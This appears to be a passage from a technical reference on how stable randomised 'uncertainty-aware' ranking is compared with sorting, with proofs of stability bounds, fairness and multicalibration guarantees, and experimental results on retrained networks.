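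Reinforcement learning has this problem too. It trains a system to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The system's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. For language models, the reward often comes from another model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so the reward is itself a noisy prediction. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analysed how the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly.

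The long-run value of each action changes smoothly with the rewards. If no reward changes by more than ε, no value changes by more than ε/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The policy then takes the action with the highest value, and that action can change abruptly when the values change slightly. Xu proves that the policy changes continuously if each situation has a single best action under the original reward and all rewards close to it. If several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only best action. The proof adds ε to the value of one of the tied actions and derives a reward that produces the new values. This reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + d)ε.

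Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. With ten tied actions, each has a probability of 1/10. If a change in reward breaks the tie in favor of one action, its probability becomes 1, so the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.9, however small the change was. Xu argues that ties are common in language models, since a reward based only on the final answer is the same for every line of reasoning that reaches it.

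These proofs are sound, but they concern the exactly optimal policy, which real training only approximates. Xu's experiment is weak evidence that the jumps occur in practice. It compared two training runs of a large model, with one of three reward models changed slightly between them, and found large differences on several tests of safety and human values. Each version was trained only once, so ordinary training noise could explain some or all of the difference.

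Entropy regularisation removes the jump. It adds a bonus to the reward for spreading probability over several actions, and a number called the temperature, τ, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then gives better actions higher probabilities but never settles on one. Xu proves that, in every situation,

total variation distance between the two policies ≤ (largest change in reward) / (2τ(1 − d)).

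With τ = 0.5 and d = 0.9, changing the reward by 0.01 changes the probability of any action by at most 0.1. This bound is a Lipschitz condition, like γ-stability, and the policy satisfies it by randomizing its choice of action.

Randomising means that the policy sometimes takes an action with a lower value. A lower temperature makes this rarer but weakens the guarantee. At τ = 0.05, the bound allows the same change of 0.01 in the reward to alter the policy completely. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026), a study of systems in which many agents learn together, shows that as the temperature approaches zero, the policy becomes deterministic and sensitive again.

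## How does drawing labels at random make a ranking stable?

Uncertainty-aware ranking avoids the jumps of sorting by turning the predicted probabilities directly into odds. Like an entropy-regularised policy in reinforcement learning, it randomises, but nobody has to choose a temperature. The amount of randomness depends on how unsure the model is about the candidates. The rule has three steps:

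1. For each candidate, draw one label from the distribution in that candidate's row of the prediction matrix, independently of everyone else.
2. Sort the candidates by the labels drawn, best label first.
3. Put candidates who drew the same label in random order, with every order equally likely.

In the earlier example, retraining lowered A's probability of being qualified from 0.60 to 0.50 and raised B's from 0.50 to 0.55. Four combinations of labels are possible.

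| Labels drawn | Probability before | Probability after | A's chance of first place, given these labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is qualified | 0.300 | 0.225 | 1 |
| Only B is qualified | 0.200 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Both are qualified | 0.300 | 0.275 | 1/2 |
| Neither is qualified | 0.200 | 0.225 | 1/2 |

Before retraining, A's overall chance of first place is 0.30 plus half of 0.50, or 0.55. Afterwards it is 0.475. If a and b are the two probabilities of being qualified, the general formula is

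A's chance of first place = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

Sorting reverses the order of A and B, while this rule changes the probability that A ranks above B by 0.075. That probability passes smoothly through 1/2 when a and b are equal.

The rule uses only the order of the labels, so an employer who values the three labels at 1, 2 and 3 points gets the same odds as one who values them at 1, 2 and 100. If the model assigns each candidate a single label with probability 1 and no two candidates share a label, the lottery always ranks the candidates by label.

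### Possible futures

Singh, Kempe and Joachims proposed the rule in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* for fairness rather than stability. They start from an axiom about merit, the quality that the decision maker cares about but cannot yet observe, such as later job performance. Suppose candidate A's merit is at least as high as candidate B's with probability ρ. A fair rule must then treat A at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. They motivate the axiom with two applicants whose grade averages are 3.9 and 3.8. The difference is weak evidence that the applicant with the 3.9 is better, yet sorting by grades puts her first every time.

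For longer lists, each candidate's chance of a place in the top k must be at least her probability of being among the k best. Over all candidates, the chances and the probabilities each add up to k, so if no candidate's chance is below her probability, none can be above it. Only one matrix of rank probabilities therefore meets the requirement for every k, and drawing merits at random and sorting candidates by them produces it.

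Devic and colleagues describe each draw as a possible future. The rule ranks A above B at least as often as A turns out better than B in these futures. For example, if A is better in 60% of futures and B is better in the other 40%, the rule ranks A higher 60% of the time and B higher 40% of the time.

Devic and colleagues also changed the original rule in two ways. First, they break ties at random. Singh, Kempe and Joachims assumed that no two candidates ever have equal merit, which is unrealistic when there are only two or three labels. Before retraining, A is better than B in 30% of futures, B is better in 20%, and they tie in the other half, which random tie-breaking divides equally between them. Second, Devic and colleagues assume that the labels are independent, which makes the odds much easier to compute. The original rule allowed merits to be correlated, as when a lenient teacher inflates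 the grades of a whole class.

Organisations have used similar methods. Singh, Kempe and Joachims built a system that recommended papers to people attending KDD 2020, a data-mining conference, and for half of its users they adjusted the rankings to be fairer to the papers. Devic and colleagues also point to the NBA, the American basketball league, which uses a lottery to decide the order in which teams choose new players. A team's "merit" in this lottery is its need for better players, which its results in the previous season indicate imperfectly.

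### Computing the odds

An employer who wants only a ranking can run the three steps once, which takes a fraction of a second even for thousands of candidates. But nobody can check the odds from a single draw, so the employer may also want to compute the whole rank-probability matrix. One way is to simulate the lottery 100,000 times, which estimates every entry with a standard error of at most 0.0016.

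Devic and colleagues give an exact method, a dynamic program, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. If a candidate draws the label "suitable", her chance of each position depends only on how many rivals have a better label and how many have the same one. If four have a better label and two have the same one, she is equally likely to come fifth, sixth or seventh.

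The program finds the probability of every pair of counts by adding rivals one at a time. Let T(t, j, h) be the probability that, among the first t rivals, exactly j have the same label as she does and exactly h have a better one. With no rivals, both counts are certain to be zero, so T(0, 0, 0) = 1. For each new rival,

T(t, j, h) = s · T(t − 1, j − 1, h) + b · T(t − 1, j, h − 1) + w · T(t − 1, j, h),

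where s, b and w are the new rival's probabilities of having the same label, a better one or a worse one. Once the table includes all rivals, the program works out her chance of each position for that label. It repeats this for her other labels and averages the results, weighting each label by its predicted probability.

In an example from *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, one candidate is certainly qualified, and two others, Y and Z, are each qualified with probability 1/2. If Y draws "qualified", she ties with the certain candidate, and half the time with Z as well, so her chance of first place is the average of 1/2 and 1/3, or 5/12. If she draws "unqualified", she cannot come first, so her overall chance is 5/24. Z has the same chance, which leaves 14/24 for the certain candidate.

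Devic and colleagues give a running time proportional to n⁴ + n³m for n candidates and m labels. Their proof counts the work of building the table for only one label, and building one for every candidate and every label takes about n⁴m steps. A program can still achieve the stated time by building one table per label that includes all the candidates, then removing each candidate in turn by running the recurrence backwards. This takes about n³m steps. For 30 candidates and three labels, even the slower version needs only about 2.4 million steps. For 10,000 candidates, simulation is more practical.

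### The stability theorem

Devic and colleagues proved that uncertainty-aware ranking is anonymous and 1-stable. Anonymity follows directly because the three steps use only the predictions. Stability is harder to prove because a candidate's position depends on everyone's labels, so her chances of getting a given position can change even if her own row stays the same.

The proof treats the candidate's own row and her rivals' rows separately. Changing her own row alters how often she draws each label, which shifts her chance of landing in any given position by at most the L1 distance between her old and new rows.

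For the rivals, the proof uses a coupling, which links the random draws of two lotteries so that their results agree as often as possible. One lottery uses the old predictions and the other uses the new ones. For A, both lotteries use the same random number between 0 and 1. In the old lottery, A is qualified if the number is below 0.60, and in the new one if it is below 0.50. The two labels differ only if the number falls between 0.50 and 0.60, which happens 10% of the time. This probability equals the total variation distance between A's two rows, and any two distributions have a coupling in which the draws differ with exactly that probability.

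Now fix the candidate's own label and couple the draws of all her rivals. The chance that at least one rival's label differs between the two lotteries is at most the sum of their total variation distances. When no label differs, both counts are the same in the two lotteries, and so are her chances of each position. Devic and colleagues bound the effect of the rivals by twice this sum, which equals the L1 distance between their old and new rows. Adding the L1 distance for the candidate's own row gives the L1 distance between the two matrices, so γ = 1. (The last line of the printed proof multiplies the candidate's own total variation distance by 1/2 instead of 2, but the result is correct.)

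Coupling can also make the ranking more stable when the employer retrains the model. If the employer makes a fresh draw for A and B after retraining, the new order differs from the old one about 50% of the time, although the probability of each order changes by only 0.075. The employer could instead save the random numbers, including the one that breaks ties, and reuse them with the new predictions. The order can then change only if A's number falls between 0.50 and 0.60 or B's falls between 0.50 and 0.55. The chance of this is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

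### A shorter proof with half the constant

The rule is 1/2-stable. The following proof was written for this reference and does not appear in the paper, but each step is standard.

For a candidate i and a position k, let λ be the list of labels drawn for all n candidates. Given λ, the candidate's chance of position k is a number f(λ) between 0 and 1. If the candidates who share i's label occupy position k, f(λ) is 1 divided by the number of candidates with that label. Otherwise it is 0. The predictions P affect how likely each list of labels is but not f, so the entry r(P) for candidate i and position k is the average of f(λ) over the lists drawn from P.

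If the predictions change from P to P′, some lists become less likely and others become more likely. The total probability that moves from one group to the other is the total variation distance between the two joint distributions of labels. Because f is always between 0 and 1, moving an amount δ of probability changes its average by at most δ. Therefore

change in the rank probability ≤ total variation distance between the joint distributions
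≤ sum of the candidates' total variation distances
= ½ · ‖P − P′‖₁.

The second inequality follows from applying the same coupling argument to all n candidates at once. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, states this bound and a slightly sharper one for two components. If the components' distances are δ₁ and δ₂, the joint distance is at most δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂.

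The numbers for A and B show how much each step gives away.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Change in A's chance of first place | 0.075 |
| Total variation distance between the joint distributions | 0.100 |
| Sum of the two candidates' distances, the bound for γ = 1/2 | 0.150 |
| L1 distance between the prediction matrices, the bound for γ = 1 | 0.300 |

The published proof gives a bound that is looser than necessary by a factor of 2 because it adds gains and losses instead of subtracting one from the other. When some lists become more likely and others less likely, their effects on a candidate's chance partly cancel.

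The shorter proof also covers more than single positions. Random tie-breaking works the same way whatever the predictions are, and passing two distributions through the same random procedure cannot increase the total variation distance between them. This fact is known as the data processing inequality, and Kontorovich uses it in his own proofs. The chance of any event that depends on the final ranking, such as A finishing above B or a candidate making the top ten, therefore changes by at most half the L1 distance. An employer with ten interview places doesn't have to multiply γ by ten, as it would with γ-stable rules in general.

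The same reasoning improves the guarantee with the L1 distance on both sides. Each candidate's distribution over positions changes by at most half of ‖P − P′‖₁ in total variation, so her row of the rank-probability matrix changes by at most ‖P − P′‖₁ in L1 distance. The matrix therefore changes by at most n times ‖P − P′‖₁, whereas the general conversion gives a factor of n². For 30 candidates, the factor falls from 900 to 30.

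Only the second inequality depends on the labels being independent. If the labels are correlated, a candidate's chances still change by no more than the distance between the joint distributions. But the joint distribution can change while every row of the prediction matrix stays the same, so a bound based on the rows alone no longer holds.

### Why the constant cannot be smaller

With three or more labels, no constant below 1/2 works. Devic and colleagues show this with a list in which every candidate but one is certain to have the middle label. With labels ordered from worst to best, the remaining candidate's row changes from (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (1, 0, 0). Before the change, she comes first half the time and last half the time. Afterwards, she always comes last. Her chance of last place rises by 1/2 and the L1 distance between the matrices is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the ratio of the rise to the distance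 is exactly 1/2. The paper prints 0 instead of 1 for her new chance of last place, but the difference is 1/2 either way.

With only two labels there is no middle group, so a candidate ties with someone unless everyone else has the other label. Suppose all the others are certainly unqualified, and one candidate goes from certainly qualified to certainly unqualified. Her chance of first place falls from 1 to 1/n, because she now ties with everyone. The L1 distance between her two predictions is 2, so the ratio of the change in chance to the change in prediction is (1 − 1/n)/2. For two candidates this is 1/4, the same as in the example of A and B, where the changes were 0.075 and 0.30. For 30 candidates it is 0.48, so having only two labels hardly helps in a long list.

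### Continuous scores

Many models predict a score on a continuous scale, such as first-year sales, instead of a label. If the model gives each candidate a probability density over scores, the rule can draw a score from each density and rank the candidates by those scores. Ties then have probability zero, so the dynamic program's counts of equal labels are unnecessary. Devic and colleagues prove that this version is also 1-stable when the distance between two densities is the total area between their curves. The shorter proof also applies here and again gives 1/2.

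The continuous version includes two well-known ranking methods. The Plackett–Luce method fills the positions one at a time. It chooses the candidate for first place with probability proportional to e to the power of her score, then chooses second place from the remaining candidates in the same way, and so on. *PLR* (2026), a method for ordering the examples in a language model's prompt, generates many orders quickly with a shortcut that gives the same odds. For each item, it draws a number u between 0 and 1 and adds −log(−log u), called Gumbel noise, to the item's score. It then sorts the items once.

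The Thurstone method draws its noise from a normal distribution. The choice of distribution matters. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) cites a 1977 result by Yellott that only Gumbel noise gives the Plackett–Luce odds, if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every candidate. Both methods treat a candidate's true merit as her score plus random noise, and Devic and colleagues point out that both are forms of uncertainty-aware ranking.

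The theorem bounds the effect of changes in the noisy distributions, but an employer would normally want to know the effect of changes in the scores. The density of Gumbel noise is never higher than 1/e, or about 0.37, so changing a candidate's score by δ changes the distribution of her noisy score by at most 0.37δ in total variation. By the shorter proof, no candidate's chance of being ranked in any given position changes by more than 0.37 times the sum of the absolute changes in the scores. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the factor is about 0.40/σ.

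If the score is the probability of being qualified, the total change in the scores is half the L1 distance, so Plackett–Luce is γ-stable with γ of about 0.18. This guarantee is stronger than 1/2, but only because the ranking depends less on the predictions. If one candidate has a 0.9 probability of being qualified and another 0.1, uncertainty-aware ranking puts the stronger one first 90% of the time, while Plackett–Luce does so only 69% of the time. Multiplying every score by 10 before adding the noise raises this to more than 99.9%, but also makes γ ten times as large. Someone has to choose this multiplier, which works like a temperature, while uncertainty-aware ranking doesn't need one because it draws labels using the model's predicted probabilities.

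### What happened when researchers retrained the networks

Devic and colleagues also applied the rule to the pairs of retrained networks that showed how often sorting changes the order. The census data had 378,817 records of people in California and two labels (employed and not employed). The student data had 4,424 records and three labels (dropped out, still enrolled and graduated). The networks' accuracy was about 75–80% on the census data and 70–75% on the student data. For the same groups of 30 people, the researchers compared the rank-probability matrices from the two networks' predictions. The table gives averages over the 150 comparisons for each data set and two benchmarks.

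| Quantity | Census data | Student data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any rank probability, uncertainty-aware ranking | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Largest change in any rank probability, sorting | 0.947 | 0.680 |
| L1 distance between the prediction matrices | 0.971 | 0.653 |
| Half the L1 distance, the bound for γ = 1/2 | 0.486 | 0.327 |
| Chance of each position in a uniform lottery (1/30) | 0.033 | 0.033 |

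The changes under uncertainty-aware ranking were about 1/44 of the guaranteed limit on the census data and 1/27 on the student data. Devic and colleagues call the rankings extremely stable on this evidence. But with 30 positions, the average probability of any given position is only 1/30, so a change of 0.011 is about a third of the average.

A person's chances of several positions can also change together. Suppose 15 of the 30 people draw the label "employed". Each of them has a 1/15 chance of each of the top 15 positions. If one person's predicted probability of employment rises by 0.16, her chance of each of these positions rises by only about 0.011, but her chance of finishing in the top half rises by about 0.16. The experiment doesn't show whether changes this large occurred, because it reports only the largest change in a single entry.

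Ties are one reason the changes were so small compared with the bound. The theorem's worst case is a candidate who is certain to get a particular position with one label and never gets it with another. With 30 people and only two or three labels, large groups tie, so changing one person's label makes only a small difference to the probability of each of many positions.

The bound also adds up the changes for all candidates as if they never overlapped. On the census data, the average L1 distance of 0.971 corresponds to a change of about 0.016 in each person's probability of employment. If the probabilities for 30 people all rose by that amount, from just below 1/2 to just above it, their total variation distances would sum to 0.49. But a theorem of Kontorovich's limits the distance between the joint distributions to 0.016 × √30, or about 0.09. The limit is much smaller than the sum because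 each label is close to a coin flip, which makes thirty small shifts hard to detect in the labels drawn.

This saving disappears when the model is nearly certain. If 30 people each go from no chance of being employed to a 1/30 chance, the sum of the distances is 1 and the joint distance is 0.64. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers both cases. When n candidates all move from probability p to probability q, the joint distance is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

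1, n·|p − q| and √n·|p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

For probabilities near 1/2, the last expression is usually the smallest, so the distance grows with √n instead of n. For probabilities close to 0 or 1, its denominator is small, and the sum n·|p − q| can be the better estimate. An employer whose model is confident about most applicants can therefore expect a smaller margin below the guarantee than the experiment found.

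The comparison with sorting also needs care, because a single reversed pair counts as a change of 1, and a uniform lottery, which ignores the predictions, would have scored a perfect 0. Uncertainty-aware ranking did use the predictions. In a related test, it placed people with high predicted scores nearer the top than a uniform lottery or Plackett–Luce did.

The experiment probably understates the noise an employer would face, because the two networks in each pair shared their starting weights and training data. The 150 comparisons also came from only 15 pairs of networks, so they provide less evidence than 150 independent comparisons would.

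## What does a stable rule guarantee?

The definition of γ-stability compares two sets of predictions for the same people. A stable rule also limits how differently it treats two similar people on one list, and how far its ranking can be from the one perfect predictions would give. The first guarantee is useful for lists of any length, but the second, at least in its published form, is often too weak to use for more than a few dozen candidates.

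### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues call a classifier individually fair if it treats similar people similarly. They assume a metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, so that two applicants with nearly the same skills are at a distance near 0. Devic and colleagues apply the idea to a model's predictions. A model f is (β, d)-individually fair if

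‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ ≤ β · d(x, x′) for all people x and x′.

Individual fairness is a Lipschitz condition on the model, and γ-stability is a Lipschitz condition on the rule. The two conditions combine because the rule takes the model's predictions as input. If the model is individually fair and the rule is anonymous and γ-stable, then for any two people on the same list, their chances of getting any given position differ by at most 2βγ · d.

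To prove this, we swap the two people's rows in the prediction matrix. Each row changes by at most β · d, so the L1 distance between the old and new matrices is at most 2β · d. By γ-stability, no one's chance of any position changes by more than 2βγ · d. By anonymity, the swap gives the first person the chances that the second had before, so the two people's chances of any position differ by at most 2βγ · d.

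In the earlier example, A has a 0.60 probability of being qualified and B has 0.50, so their rows are 0.20 apart. Uncertainty-aware ranking is 1/2-stable, so their chances of first place can differ by at most 0.20. It gives A a 0.55 chance and B a 0.45 chance, while sorting gives them 1 and 0.

The limit doesn't weaken as the list gets longer, because the swap changes only two rows. The shorter stability proof shows that, under uncertainty-aware ranking, the limit also applies to the chance of a place in the top k. If β is 1 and two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of an interview differ by at most five percentage points, whether the list has 10 names or 10,000.

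Dwork and colleagues point out that any further processing of a classifier's random outcomes preserves individual fairness, which is another form of the data processing inequality. This applies to uncertainty-aware ranking because it processes only the labels it has drawn, whereas sorting uses the probabilities directly.

The metric is the weak point of this guarantee, because few employers have one. Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one. Without a metric, an employer can still use an intermediate step of the proof, which shows that two people's chances differ by at most 2γ times the L1 distance between their rows. But this bound only protects people to whom the model gives similar predictions. If the model gives two equally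 able applicants very different predictions, the rule may treat them very differently.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes fairness as a kind of stability. It proves that a predictor is individually fair with constant L if and only if, for every ρ, moving any person by a distance of at most ρ changes that person's prediction by at most Lρ. It treats gaps between groups in a similar way. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate falls linearly from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population rises from 0 to 1. The size of the slope, 0.4, is the gap between the groups. This kind of stability covers changes to the people while the model stays fixed, so a stable predictor can still change when an engineer retrains it.

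### How close is the ranking to the true one?

The definition of γ-stability covers any two prediction matrices, so one of them can hold the true probabilities. If each person's predicted row is within ε of her true row in L1 distance, the two matrices for n people are at most nε apart. Every rank probability is then within γnε of its value under the true probabilities.

With γ = 1/2, n = 100 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 1, which any ranking satisfies, so it guarantees nothing. Yet hardly any real model is accurate enough to reach ε = 0.02, which with two labels means that each candidate's predicted probability of being qualified is correct to within one percentage point. For 30 candidates and the same ε, the limit is 0.3, about nine times a candidate's average chance of getting any given position. The limit falls below that average only if ε is under 2/n², or about 0.002.

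The bound sometimes far overstates the effect of prediction errors. If the model gives all 100 candidates a 0.50 probability and the truth is 0.51 for all of them, the error has no effect, because an anonymous rule gives identical candidates a 1/100 chance of every position either way. But small errors can also add up to an effect almost as large as the bound allows. Suppose one candidate is certainly "suitable" and the other 99 are certainly "irrelevant", but the model gives each of the 99 a 0.01 probability of being "extremely relevant". With the true probabilities, the suitable candidate always comes first. With the predictions, she comes first only if none of the 99 is drawn as "extremely relevant", which has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37.

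Nobody can check ε directly, because an employer sees whether a person turned out to be qualified, not the probability that she would be. Devic and colleagues point out that learning every individual's true probability generally takes data or computing time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Averages over groups are much easier to learn and check.

### Accuracy for groups

A model is multiaccurate if its predictions are correct on average for every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, such as women, people over 50 and women over 50. In the version that Devic and colleagues use, the condition is

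|average over the population of 1(x ∈ S) · (f*(x)ℓ − f(x)ℓ)| ≤ α for every group S and label ℓ,

where f* gives the true probabilities and 1(x ∈ S) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

Because people outside the group count as zeros in the average, the same α allows larger errors for smaller groups. If a group is 5% of the population and α is 0.01, its members' predictions can be wrong by 0.20 on average. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) also averages over the whole population, and its limit on a group's classification errors divides by the group's share. Devic and colleagues note that if every individual counts as a group, the guarantee approaches accuracy for each person as α goes to zero. But in a population of a million, α would have to be below one in a million to limit the error in a single person's prediction.

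Kim and colleagues also give a method for making an existing model multiaccurate. A second learning program, the auditor, searches for a pattern in the model's errors on a small set of labelled cases. If it finds one above α, the method adjusts the predictions to reduce it and repeats the search on fresh cases, until the auditor finds none. In tests that included recognising gender in photographs and predicting income, the method improved accuracy for minority groups without receiving group membership as an input.

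Averages can hide errors that cancel. Suppose half of a group has a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other half has 0.3. A model that swapped the two numbers would still be correct on average for the group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which also requires predictions to be correct on average among group members with about the same prediction. The model fails this requirement because only 30% of the people it rated at 0.9 are qualified.

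A model that gave every member of the group 0.6 would satisfy both conditions for that group, but its predictions would be too low for the stronger half. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use large collections, such as all groups that a combination of four attributes can describe. If one of those groups consists of the stronger half, a model that gives everyone 0.6 no longer satisfies the conditions, so the protection depends on which groups the collection includes.

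*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) points out that multicalibration is harder to achieve with many labels, because each prediction is then a row of probabilities instead of a single number. Devic and colleagues use a version that checks every combination of intervals in which the probabilities can lie. With intervals of width 0.1, that is 1,000 combinations for three labels and 100,000 for five, although many are impossible because each row must sum to 1.

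### From fair predictions to fair rankings

Devic and colleagues prove in their main theorem that uncertainty-aware ranking carries these group guarantees over to the ranking. To define the group error for a group S and position k, n people are drawn at random from the population and one of them is picked at random. The group error is the average difference between her chance of position k under the true probabilities and her chance under the predictions, with the difference counted as 0 if she is not in S. If the collection of groups includes the whole population, this error is at most m·n·α in either direction for every group and position. With a multicalibrated model, the same limit applies to members of the group with similar predictions.

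The proof by Devic and colleagues separates errors about the candidate from errors about her rivals. Errors in the group's own predictions contribute at most α for each label, or mα across all m labels. The rivals are random draws from the population, so individual errors cancel out and only the average prediction over the population matters. That average is within mα of the truth in L1 distance, so each of the n − 1 rivals contributes at most mα. The total is therefore at most m·n·α.

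How useful is this limit? The following check is this reference's own calculation. Multiplying the group error by n gives the change in the probability that a member of the group takes position k. The candidates' chances of a given position sum to 1, so this probability can't change by more than 1, and the group error can't exceed 1/n whatever the model predicts. The theorem is therefore informative only if m·n·α is below 1/n, or

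α < 1/(m·n²).

For 30 candidates and three labels, α must be below about 0.0004. Just estimating a share near one half with a standard error that small takes about 1.8 million labelled cases. Most employers have far fewer, and they learn how well people do the job only if they hire them.

### A bound without the factor n

A different argument, also original to this reference, removes the factor n. Each person on the list gives a pair consisting of whether she belongs to the group and which label she draws. The people are drawn at random from the population, so the n pairs are independent and identically distributed. The argument compares the distribution of a single pair under the true probabilities with its distribution under the predictions.

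For people in the group, the probability of each label differs by at most α. For people outside it, the probability differs by at most 2α, because the error outside the group is the error for the whole population minus the error for the group. Adding these over m labels gives an L1 distance of at most 3mα, so the total variation distance for one pair is at most 1.5mα, and for all n pairs it is at most 1.5·m·n·α. The probability that a group member takes position k depends only on the n pairs, so it changes by no more than that. The group error is this change divided by n:

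group error ≤ 1.5 · m · α.

This is informative when α is below 2/(3mn), or about 0.0074 for 30 candidates and three labels. That threshold is 20 times the earlier one, which reduces the number of labelled cases needed from 1.8 million to about 4,600. The reduction is probably larger for multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that the data needed grows at least as fast as the cube of 1/α, so a 20-fold increase in α would reduce it by a factor of about 8,000. That paper measures the error somewhat differently, so this figure is only a rough guide.

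Both versions assume that the candidates are drawn at random from the population on which the employer checked the model. People who answer a particular job advertisement usually aren't. If the advertisement attracts mainly the kind of applicant the model overrates, the errors about rivals no longer cancel out. The guarantee for two similar people doesn't have this problem because it holds for any list of candidates.

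### How sorting magnifies a small bias

No limit of this kind holds for sorting. In Devic and colleagues' counterexample, the population consists equally of two types of people, and everyone has a 1/2 probability of being qualified. The model overrates the first type by a tiny amount and underrates the second by the same amount. Sorting then puts every person of the first type above every person of the second. The first type takes first place unless all n people happen to be of the second type, which has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. With the true probabilities it would take first place half the time, so the group error is

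(1/n) · (1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ),

however small the model's mistake is. Under uncertainty-aware ranking, a mistake of size t produces a group error of only (t/n)(1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ).

The table gives the values for 30 candidates when the model predicts 0.51 for one type and 0.49 for the other. Here α is 0.005, since each type is half the population.

| Quantity | Group error for first place |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware ranking | 0.0003 |
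| Limit of 1.5·m·α | 0.0150 |
| Sorting | 0.0167 |
| Largest possible value | 0.0333 |
| Published limit of m·n·α | 0.3000 |

People of the first type rank first 51% of the time under uncertainty-aware ranking and almost always under sorting. At this level of error, the published limit is too loose to distinguish the two rules, but the tighter limit is just tight enough.

The example is extreme because all people of the same type are identical. If the true probabilities within each type were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, sorting with the same 0.01 error would put someone of the first type in first place about 66% of the time, which is still a large effect for such a small bias. Uncertainty-aware ranking would again keep this figure to 51%.

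### What sorting can preserve

Deterministic rules do preserve some other benefits of calibration. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) studies rules that select people by applying a cut-off to each group's predictions. It proves that if the calibration error within a group is at most α, the share of the group that is both selected and qualified is within α of the share that the predictions imply. This holds for both sharp and random cut-offs, and for any number of candidates.

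The result concerns how many of the people selected will turn out to be qualified, whereas Devic and colleagues' theorem compares a group's chances of selection with what they would be if the employer knew the true probabilities. A cut-off can make these chances very different. In the group whose members all received 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 selects everyone, and 60% of them are qualified, as predicted. With the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the same cut-off would have selected only half of the group.

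Calibration can also help a deterministic rule find options of high value, if the groups are chosen suitably. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that predict the value of each possible pairing and choose the set of pairings with the highest predicted total. It shows that predictions can be right on average and still lead to poor choices. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 100. A model predicts the first value correctly, but for the second it predicts 0 in 99% of cases and 10,000 in the rest. Its average prediction for the second option is 100, yet choosing the option with the higher prediction picks the worse one 99% of the time.

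The remedy is to choose the "groups" according to the decisions. The adjusted predictions must be correct on average for the pairings that the best-match rule would choose from them, and for the pairings that each alternative rule on a list would choose from the original predictions. The best-match rule then does at least as well as the best alternative on the list, up to a small error. So an employer that cares only about total value can get a guarantee without randomising. But the guarantee doesn't cover any group's chances or stability, so the chosen pairings can still change completely after retraining.

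### Biased data and correlated labels

A stable rule doesn't correct a biased prediction. Suppose A and B are equally able, but past managers underrated people like B, and a model trained on their ratings predicts a 0.60 probability that A is qualified and a 0.40 probability that B is. Uncertainty-aware ranking puts A first 60% of the time, and retraining barely changes these odds because the bias comes from the data, not from training noise. The stable rule still reduces the harm, since sorting would put A first every time.

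Multicalibration doesn't solve this either. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish bias in the training data from bias that the learning algorithm adds, and their method addresses only the second. If the recorded labels are wrong, then the "truth" in the transfer theorem is wrong in the same way, and a ranking close to it reproduces the managers' judgments.

The guarantees also depend on the labels being independent. Suppose candidate X is certainly "suitable", while Y and Z each have a 1/2 probability of being "extremely relevant" and a 1/2 probability of being "irrelevant". If their labels are independent, X should come first 1/4 of the time, when Y and Z are both "irrelevant". But if Y and Z come from the same college and the only doubt is whether it inflates its grades, they are either both "extremely relevant" or both "irrelevant", and X should come first 1/2 of the time. The prediction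 matrix is the same and exactly right in both cases, so ε is 0, but the rule still gives X a 1/4 chance of first place in the second case, which is too low by 1/4. Devic and colleagues leave correlated labels as an open problem, both for the ranking and for the data from which the model learns.

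## What does stability cost in the quality of decisions?

A lottery can never have a higher expected value than the best fixed choice, according to the decision maker's own estimates. Its expected value is an average over the choices it might draw, and at least one of those choices is as good as the average. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves this for any funder who trusts a complete probability model of its proposals. A stable rule that uses the predictions has to randomise, so it usually gives up some value. The size of the loss depends on the rule and on how strongly it reacts to the predictions.

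### The cost for a ranking

To measure the value of a ranking, Devic and colleagues gave each position a weight (1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and so on), multiplied it by the predicted value of the person in that position, and added up the results. On the census data, a person's value was the predicted probability of employment. On the student data, it was the expected score when dropping out counts as 1, still being enrolled as 2 and graduating as 3. They rescaled the totals so that the best order scores 1 and the reverse order scores 0. The table gives averages over 30 trained networks for lists of 60 people. The results for 20 and 40 people were almost the same.

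| Rule | Census data | Student data |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty-aware ranking | 0.727 | 0.857 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.624 | 0.767 |
| Random order | 0.550 | 0.562 |

These figures make the loss in decision quality look smaller than it is, because a random order already scores about 0.55. When the baseline is a random order instead of the worst one, uncertainty-aware ranking kept only 39% of the advantage of sorting on the census data and 67% on the student data. Its lead over Plackett–Luce means little, because the researchers did not tune the multiplier that sets how closely Plackett–Luce follows the scores.

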